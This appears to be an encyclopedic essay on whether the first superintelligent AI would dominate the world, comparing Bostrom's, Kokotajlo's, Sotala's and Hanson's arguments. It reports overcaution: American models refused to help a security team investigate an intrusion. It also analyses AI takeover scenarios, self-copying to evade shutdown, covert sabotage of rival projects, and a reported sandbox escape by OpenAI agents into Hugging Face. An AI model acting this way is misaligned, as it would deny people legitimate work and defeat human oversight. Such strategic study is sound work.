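# Whether the First Advanced AI Would Dominate, and Whether It Matters Which Country Builds It

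## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day become better than people at most intellectual work, including building AI. For more than twenty years, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about what would happen to the first such system and whoever controlled it. Some expect a lead that nobody could overcome, leaving one system or one group of people to rule alone. Others expect rivals to catch up, as they have with most technologies. A more political dispute is whether it matters if the United States, China or some other country builds that first system.

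Different answers support opposite policies. If the first builder would gain power over everyone else, and some builders would rule far better than others, a government has reason to get there first even at great sacrifice. But if a builder who hurries is likely to lose control of the AI, racing endangers everyone, including the winner. Public debate often fails to separate these points, partly because people use words such as "first" and "dominate" in several senses.

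### Ruling alone, or not

The usual term for rule by a single power is "singleton". Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

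The agency in this definition could take many forms. Bostrom, a philosopher, gives as examples a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. A treaty body would also qualify if it could enforce its rules on every state, which the United Nations cannot. Even a moral code might qualify. If enough people adopted a code that told them to favor others who followed it, holdouts would have an interest in joining, and the code could spread until it coordinated the whole world without anything resembling a government. A singleton does not have to be oppressive. It could allow many different kinds of people to pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine acting as a singleton might do little more than guarantee security in the background.

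Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". All of them could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no one can safely hold back alone. The drawback is that a bad singleton would be harder to correct. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. A singleton has no independent states outside it to do any of these things.

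Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. He points to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This gives little support to any forecast about AI. His hypothesis is a much weaker claim than that the first very advanced AI will become a singleton, because it doesn't specify when a singleton would form or who would rule. A world federation that formed peacefully in 2300 would confirm his hypothesis.

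The stronger claim depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom introduced the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state whose AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons in one night might have such an advantage. How large a lead is needed depends on the period. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Having the advantage is also different from using it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, distinguishes whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from whether it will then make itself a singleton.

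The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, or the states and companies that run them, limit one another's power. An example would be American and Chinese systems of similar strength, each able to deter the other.

### Capable machines and the loss of control over them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A summary of *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a more concrete test, which is whether AI can completely automate the jobs that people do remotely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires a system to equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires this on only most tasks,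 but the system must match the most competent humans. These differences help explain why a few experts say AGI is already here while many others expect it within a decade.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A system would be superintelligent if, for example, it could discover in a week what would take the world's physicists generations, and did as well in other fields.

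Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might last a weekend, and a slow one twenty years. Takeoff could be fast because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on AI coding agents.

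Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to that place" equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

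Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. One example would be an AI that copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and kept running after its developer switched off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly broader definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts. It requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so it also covers some systems that humans could still bring back under control.

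Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but its makers could delete it at any time. Conversely, someone could instruct an AI to escape human control, and it would then be doing what a human wanted. The remedies also differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "alignment" for creating or modifying AI so that it has the intended behavior, goals and values, and "control" for monitoring the finished system and intervening where needed.

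An incident from July 2026 falls somewhere in between. *China has subverted the AI race* (Geoffrey Cain, 2026) describes how two OpenAI programs, which the company had set to practice hacking inside a supposedly sealed computer, found a gap and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Cain's account, the programs were looking for a file that their task required them to find, not rebelling. The containment failed, but the attack ended and investigators began examining the traces, so the incident was far from a case of a system that nobody can stop.

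In arguments about head starts, the lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. If a laboratory in San Francisco reaches a capability in January and one in Hangzhou matches it in June, the lag is five months. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from leader to followers through publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft, and it tends to shorten the lag. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. It depends on specialized chips, which a government can refuse to export. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. For example, companies would be pacing if they agreed to hold back their next models for six months of testing.

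### First system, first company, first country

President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The winner could be a machine, a company or a state, and a victory for one is not necessarily a victory for the others.

If the first superintelligent system comes to dominate, its maker will dominate with it only by keeping control of it. Otherwise, the system would rule the company that built it along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could become the first ruler of the world, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that position itself.

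Conversely, one company's AI could be used everywhere without anyone or anything ruling the world. Grace notes that the copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control the copies and use them for different ends. For example, a company might sell versions of its system to many organizations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. That AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but its copies would be acting on behalf of much of society.

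Companies, in turn, operate under governments. Grace's guide distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from the people who control it, and adds that large powers which see an intelligence explosion coming may want to monitor the project or take it over. A mild case of government override occurred in June 2026, as Cain recounts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which briefly had no equal, on June 9, and a US export-control order then cut off access to the model until July 1. A lead that is decisive for a country may also be of little use to a firm. When readers of the guide discussed whether the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world, Grace found the idea plausible, but thought that any small group inside the project would have found it hard.

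A country can also do well without having the leading company. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that no single Chinese developer may ever beat the top American laboratories on every measure, but that China could compete through many firms, each ahead in something different. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has pulled ahead in AI video. If one or two such firms fell behind, China would still be at the frontier.

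Even the country that builds a model and the country that uses it can differ. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team asked the most advanced American models to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused, apparently because their training against assisting intrusions also covered investigating one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines instead. Proving that the first system will dominate would therefore not by itself settle anything about Anthropic or the United States.

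### Who is in the contest

As of December 2026, a few American companies lead. Gul describes the frontier (the most capable models in existence) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Dozens of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, trail them by a margin that commentators put at weeks or months. China is especially strong in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, and on December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external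 auditor*. In China, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, official policy and the industry's own constraints push developers toward other kinds of progress, and Gul sees more interest there in practical applications than in attempts at AGI. Cooperation between the two governments is limited. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

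### Four positions

There are four main positions in the debate. The first is that a single system will come to dominate, because takeoff could be fast enough to leave every rival far behind. The second is that several systems will stay in balance, because new technologies usually spread before anyone can turn a lead into supremacy. The third is that the outcome depends on which country leads. People who hold this view, including Aschenbrenner, argue that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, so the right country must have it first. The fourth, held by their critics, is that racing is dangerous whoever wins, because haste raises the chance of war or of losing control of the technology.

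These positions answer different questions. Dominance and balance are rival forecasts of how many independent powers will remain. The leading-country position is about whose purposes will prevail, and the case against racing is about how the competition affects everyone's safety. Only the two forecasts exclude each other, and both could still come true at different times if a balance held for some decades and then collapsed.

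Someone who expects the first superintelligence to rule alone, and who thinks nobody yet knows how to align it, has good reason to find its nationality irrelevant, because an American system that ignores its makers is no better for Americans than a Chinese one. Someone who differed only in their view of alignment could reach the opposite conclusion. Aschenbrenner also expected superintelligence to be decisive, but wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. These two people disagree about how hard alignment is and whether a leader would really slow down for it, though they may agree completely about singletons.

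The leading-country position is itself a bundle of claims. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the American version into four:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the first to have that advantage.
- The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it remains the country's best bet even after rivals react.

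Mateusz says most of the discussion is about the last claim and takes the others for granted. But a person could accept that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one and still reject the race because they think China's reaction would leave both countries worse off.

Mateusz doubts that the first advanced AI would dominate and also opposes racing to build it. In Mateusz's view, an AI might be able to wreck civilization but unable to give one side control of the world without unacceptable moral harm. If neither of two countries can gain a decisive advantage, racing for one could leave them in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, with more powerful weapons. Someone else might also expect rivals to persist but still want their own country to lead, because even a modest lead would bring bargaining power.

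## The case that the first system could gain a lasting lead

The idea that a single system could come to dominate goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and the first one would be the last invention people needed to make. If its successors also designed better machines, the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

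Later writers often quote that last sentence without its ending, in which Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, includes the ending. Good still wanted people to build such a machine soon, because he thought human survival depended on it.

Good compared machines only with people. If ten laboratories set off intelligence explosions in the same month, humanity would fall behind all ten systems, but none of them would necessarily dominate the others. Anyone who concludes that the first system will dominate also has to explain why the second would not arrive in time to prevent it.

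In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Good's idea as a question about reinvestment. People who learn more do not get better brains, but an AI that can redesign itself can use each gain in ability to make further gains. If the returns are high enough, one system could pass from modest to overwhelming ability before anyone else reacts, though Yudkowsky treats the size of those returns as an open problem. He has also described a "first-mover effect", in which the future of life from Earth depends mainly on which mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. Such a mind might build its own infrastructure very quickly by human standards, rather than wait for human factories.

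### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the fullest version of the argument, which depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far the second project is behind the first. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will ever be far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

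To find out what lags are realistic, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The lag figures are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
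| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

(Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, a year after the American one. The 36 months fit the more advanced two-stage design that the Soviet Union tested in 1955.)

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If takeoff lasted exactly one year, the leader would have finished before its rival started in three of the races and overlapped with it in the other three. This history somewhat supports Bostrom's claim that a fast takeoff would leave the winner with no close competitor, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be fast. There are also only six cases, all of them large government projects, and in many of them the follower had help from spies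 or published information.

Technological lags have shrunk over the long run. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand to learn to make porcelain. Bostrom thinks globalization and surveillance may shorten lags further but won't eliminate them. One project may have better staff or find a better idea, and a rival that chose an inferior approach could need months to switch even if it could watch everything the leader did. Secrecy is also possible in work that needs no new factories, such as cryptography, which may be a closer parallel to AI. Two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography were published in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

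### How a six-month lead could be enough

Two projects can take off at the same time and still end up far apart. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill. When the one in front reaches the top and speeds down the other side, the distance between them grows, even though neither is riding better than before.

Bostrom gives the example of a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months ahead of its rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving each system. After that point, which he calls the "crossover", the AI does most of the work and reaches strong superintelligence in three more months. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends mostly on human researchers. Bostrom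 thinks the leader could use this time to disable its competitors and make its position permanent.

In this example, the rival would stay six months behind if the leader left it alone. The difference in ability would still grow, because much more happens in each later month. The conclusion therefore depends on takeoff speeding up toward its end. If progress were even over the year, the rival would be halfway to superintelligence when the leader reached it.

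Copying could narrow the gap, because followers can usually imitate a leader more easily than the leader can invent. Bostrom describes this as a headwind against whoever is in front. But a laboratory that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy, or may lack the technology on which the newest advances depend. An AI could also be better than a human organization at keeping secrets. Large companies suffer from bureaucracy and from employees whose interests differ from the company's. The parts of an AI need not have separate interests, and a competitor could not hire them away or bribe them.

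Governments are the more obvious threat to a private project in the lead. Bostrom thinks a powerful state might take over projects at home and steal or destroy foreign ones. Seizure or theft would change who held the lead without necessarily shrinking it. He also warns that governments might fail to see an intelligence explosion coming, because the signs are hard to read or because the subject has become politically embarrassing.

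### Why an AI might use an advantage that people would not

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to rule the world. The United States did not try to conquer the world when it was the only country with atomic bombs. But Bostrom argues that several things that restrain people and governments might not restrain an AI.

An AI might take risks that people and states would refuse. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. An agent that cared only about the average result would be indifferent to that gamble, and would take it if the chance rose to 11 percent. People behave differently because each further gain is worth less to them than the last, and because they follow rules against certain acts whatever the payoff, but an AI need not share either trait.

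Another restraint on seizing power is the difficulty of trusting one's fellow conspirators. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Nothing then prevents 35 of the 60 from excluding the remaining 25, or 20 of those 35 from doing the same, so anyone in the original group might prefer to leave the rules alone. A single unified AI would not have this problem.

Uncertainty also makes sensible people hesitate before doing something irreversible, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, even when they succeed. A superintelligence might see more clearly what would follow. It might also have to do much less harm. Conquest with atomic bombs in the 1940s would have meant killing people on an enormous scale, but a country with a large enough lead might disarm all the others without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

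All this removes some reasons to expect restraint, but an AI would not necessarily be reckless, since developers might train one to be at least as cautious as a government. The point about conspirators assumes that the AI acts as one agent, which may be wrong if many customers run separate copies for their own purposes. If people remain in charge of the AI, they will still fear loss and distrust one another. The AI would mainly help them by making it easier to act and to predict the result.

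### A lasting lead without a fast takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. Many people who doubt that takeoff will be fast conclude the opposite. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave a chance of at least 30 percent that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

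Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have been a clear favorite against the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would match a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is twenty times the normal pace, and an eighteen-month lead would equal thirty years of progress at the normal pace.

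Readers of Kokotajlo's post doubted its historical argument. One argued that Germany's army would soon have run out of fuel in 1910, because the world could not yet have supplied it. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly the technological lead that Kokotajlo described and still suffered a political defeat. Size is also a problem, because Kokotajlo took the thirty-year figure from great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has only about a hundred-thousandth of those resources.

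### The rest of the world combined

Kokotajlo often met the more general objection that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to overtake everyone, and that no project comes close to that today. Christiano estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's reading guide that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

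Kokotajlo answered that the leader doesn't have to out-invent the world, because it can use the world's inventions as well as its own. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project finds new ideas and either keeps them secret or publishes them for everybody to use. The project with the most secret ideas therefore has more ideas than any other, even though its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, that advantage in ideas will grow.

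This argument holds only if the project can keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected AI research to speed up much more than spying, since spies would still be people who had to infiltrate human institutions. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but secrets are harder to keep across an entire economy than within one company. The project also would not have to sell its discoveries immediately, because investors, a parent company or a government could fund it for years, as Google's parent company had funded DeepMind while the laboratory was losing money.

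Weaker projects might form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. If such a coalition succeeded, it would in effect be a new leading project and could gain the decisive advantage itself.

In the scenario he considered realistic, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead. Leaks and sales reduce this to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months are worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. (At 10 to 100 times the old speed they would be worth only 5 to 50, so his figures require a further acceleration.)

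### Kokotajlo's mistake

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo realized that an important part of the argument was wrong. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a leader has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival finds 50 new ideas a year. The leader is two years ahead. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster, it will find those 100 ideas in about ten weeks, so the lead shrinks to ten weeks even though the leader still has all its secrets. To stay two years ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas.

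Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

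Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of that size are common. But he gave up the claim that a project could easily keep such a lead. If the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He wrote in the discussion that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

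The correction weakens Bostrom's example less than Kokotajlo's. After the crossover, Bostrom's leader improves mostly through its own work, so nothing moves its rival forward at the same rate, whereas Kokotajlo's leader depends on discoveries that everyone can use. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends largely on what share of progress comes from inside the leading project. Kokotajlo suggested that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

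Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running enormous numbers of copies of its best few AIs, so that about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". That would be an extreme concentration of power, but not a singleton unless those minds joined forces.

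### A few crucial abilities instead of superintelligence

An AI might not have to be better than people at everything to defeat them. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, argues that the usual focus on superintelligence is too narrow, because an AI could have the particular abilities that a takeover requires and be rather poor at other things. Sotala concentrates on manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

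How capable the first system would need to be depends on others' defenses and on what else an attack requires. The same skill at designing pathogens is more dangerous where protection against disease is weak. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, points out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, whereas cyberweapons require only a computer.

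One of Sotala's scenarios ends in dominance without any intelligence explosion. Google begins following an AI's strategic advice, which is so good that the company becomes too powerful for society to stop. Code written by the AI quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. The AI remains confined and officially only gives advice, but in practice it is in control. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala adds that an AI that had gained power gradually could later find a way to increase it suddenly.

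But if an AI needs less of an advantage to be dangerous, several AIs can more easily become dangerous. Sotala considers two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Either could be beaten by the other while it waits, so each has reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. For such cases he defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Several AIs could have that advantage at once, and perhaps none of them would win. Much of Sotala's argument therefore supports the claim that early AI could be disastrous, not that the first one will dominate.

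### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think a small group could take over a much larger society often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon. Two years later he held the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about forty thousand nearby. They collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him in 1533. Both expeditions should have failed if resources decided such contests.

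Disease and local allies helped the Spaniards a great deal. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital, killing thousands and badly weakening its army, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* recounts. Cortés took the city after a three-month siege, with help from new Indian allies, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Pizarro also found allies among peoples caught up in the Incas' internal conflicts. Historians usually attribute the conquests to a combination of causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* includes among them the conquistadors' audacity, their firearms and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

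In a comment on Grace's guide, Kokotajlo argued that Cortés's local allies don't spoil the analogy, because an AI would have human allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took the AI's advice, with the AI somehow in charge when the war ended. This is a fair reply, since many of the people who fought beside Cortés expected to gain from his victory but ended up under Spanish rule.

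Kokotajlo answers the objection about disease with a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513, Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of an epidemic. Critics reply that he captured trading ports rather than conquering civilizations.

The conquests count against the idea that a group must begin with more power than everyone else combined, but they are much weaker evidence that a short lead is enough. Europe and the Americas had developed separately for thousands of years. By Bostrom's account, wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus, a lag of about five thousand years. The Aztecs had no ally with its own guns and horses, whereas the world facing a leading AI project might include another project only a few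 months behind. These expeditions are also famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often small forces fail. And Cortés did not keep what he had won, because the Spanish crown grew uneasy about his wealth and popularity and curtailed his power.

### What the argument requires

The first system, or whoever controls it, could gain a lasting lead in the way Bostrom describes only if all of the following were true. Kokotajlo tried to argue for such a lead assuming a slower takeoff, and Sotala assuming narrower abilities, but both arguments still depend on most of these conditions.

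1. **AI can greatly accelerate its own improvement.** The returns must stay high enough to carry it well beyond human ability.
2. **The leader's progress comes largely from its own work.** If most of it comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.
3. **The lag is long compared with the takeoff.** Six months could be decisive if the last stage takes three months, but probably not if it takes ten years.
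4. **Rivals cannot close the gap by other means.** The leader has to withstand theft, imitation, the loss of staff and attempts to sabotage its work.
5. **Greater ability becomes power over others.** The leader must be able to overcome or win over opponents who have armies, nuclear weapons and AI of their own.
6. **Whoever has the advantage uses it and keeps it.** A company might hold back, or its government might take the system away. For the AI itself to rule, it would also have to escape human control or receive power from people willingly.

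## The case that several rival systems would coexist

A leader can keep its lead only if its progress comes mostly from its own work and takeoff is short compared with the time by which rivals trail it. The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the first condition since 2008, arguing that any one project depends too much on innovations made elsewhere to outgrow the rest of the world. Christiano thinks progress will be gradual enough that other systems will be almost as good as the first superintelligence when it arrives.

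### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts and a 2011 live debate in which the two argued about this. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Both expected machines to do most mental work eventually, and Hanson thought the world economy might grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than it does now. But he doubted that the leap would happen in one place. Yudkowsky imagined a small team whose AI begins to rewrite itself. Hanson pointed out that, to take over the world, this AI would have to start from almost nothing and outcompete everybody else on Earth.

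Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had chosen to work on the most powerful invention of the century and understood it years before others did, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

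Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because a better mouse does little to improve the mind of the person designing the next one. An AI, by contrast, could improve its own mind and use it to design further improvements.

Hanson also looked at the three largest jumps in the speed of growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their closest competitors. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over new land and half through their neighbors copying them or marrying into their families. Industry gave its pioneers an even smaller advantage, because they needed trading partners and others could imitate them. Hanson attributes this decline in advantage mainly to information leaking more easily. But three cases are few, and people in the countries that Europe colonized might dispute that the advantage was small. Several rival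 powers in industrial Europe balanced one another while dominating much of the rest of the world.

A secretive project also has to do without customers. Patient investors could replace the lost income, as Kokotajlo pointed out, but not the ideas that come from having many different users.

### Big insights or accumulated knowledge

How far ahead one team can get depends partly on what intelligence consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its overall design) from its content (the specific knowledge and skills it has accumulated). If AI improves mainly through a few brilliant changes to architecture, one team might find them all. If it improves mainly by adding content, and developers share content and standards, the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind.

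Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thought this was far too little, since an AI that went from unimportant to world-conquering would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected an AI that had reached some critical point to need only two to six more orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology, which would then take it much further. By his estimate, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough.

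Yudkowsky's main evidence for big insights was the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one person can. Hanson replied that the decisive human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on and accumulate discoveries, which could have made an enormous difference without much change in the brain's design. In the 2011 debate he compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which comes from thousands of small things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

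Hanson drew a similar comparison with business in a conversation summarized by Open Philanthropy (2016). Google's software gave it a large advantage in its industry, but that advantage was small compared with the world economy. If intelligence is as fragmented as the economy, an insight that helps with one kind of task won't put an AI ahead at every task.

Neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's picture has held up completely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that both made incidental predictions about what would happen before superintelligence, which can now be checked. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers now make their best models in roughly this way, by training a fairly general architecture on enormous amounts of text. But that text contains much of the human knowledge that Hanson said an AI would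 have to inherit, and the training requires very large companies, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined an AI built in a basement. The leading developers are also close together. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, written in 2026, called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call". So far this looks more like what Hanson expected, though Yudkowsky expected an AI to break away from the rest only once it could strongly improve itself.

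Hanson later restated his case more briefly in an essay quoted in *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* (2023). He argued that a runaway project would need an unusually large advance, in a technology that improves abilities broadly, and would have to keep it secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. A reader replied that large advances and broad ones would tend to come together, because an AI that could improve itself would probably make fast progress. If each condition had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, all three would hold one time in a thousand, but if the large advance and the broad one always came together, all three would hold one time in a hundred.

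### A slightly worse version comes first

Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* follows the gradualist case from Hanson to Christiano, whose argument depends less on what intelligence is made of. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that can do something astonishing, somebody will probably have built one that does it a little worse. The weaker version will already be valuable, so companies will sell it and competitors will imitate it. For example, an AI that could break into every power grid in the world would be terrifying today, but less so if slightly weaker systems had spent the previous two years finding and repairing the security flaws in those grids.

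Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. AI would also transform the world earlier than in a fast takeoff, because the weaker systems would matter so much. But he once gave about a 30 percent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10 to 20 percent to something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario.

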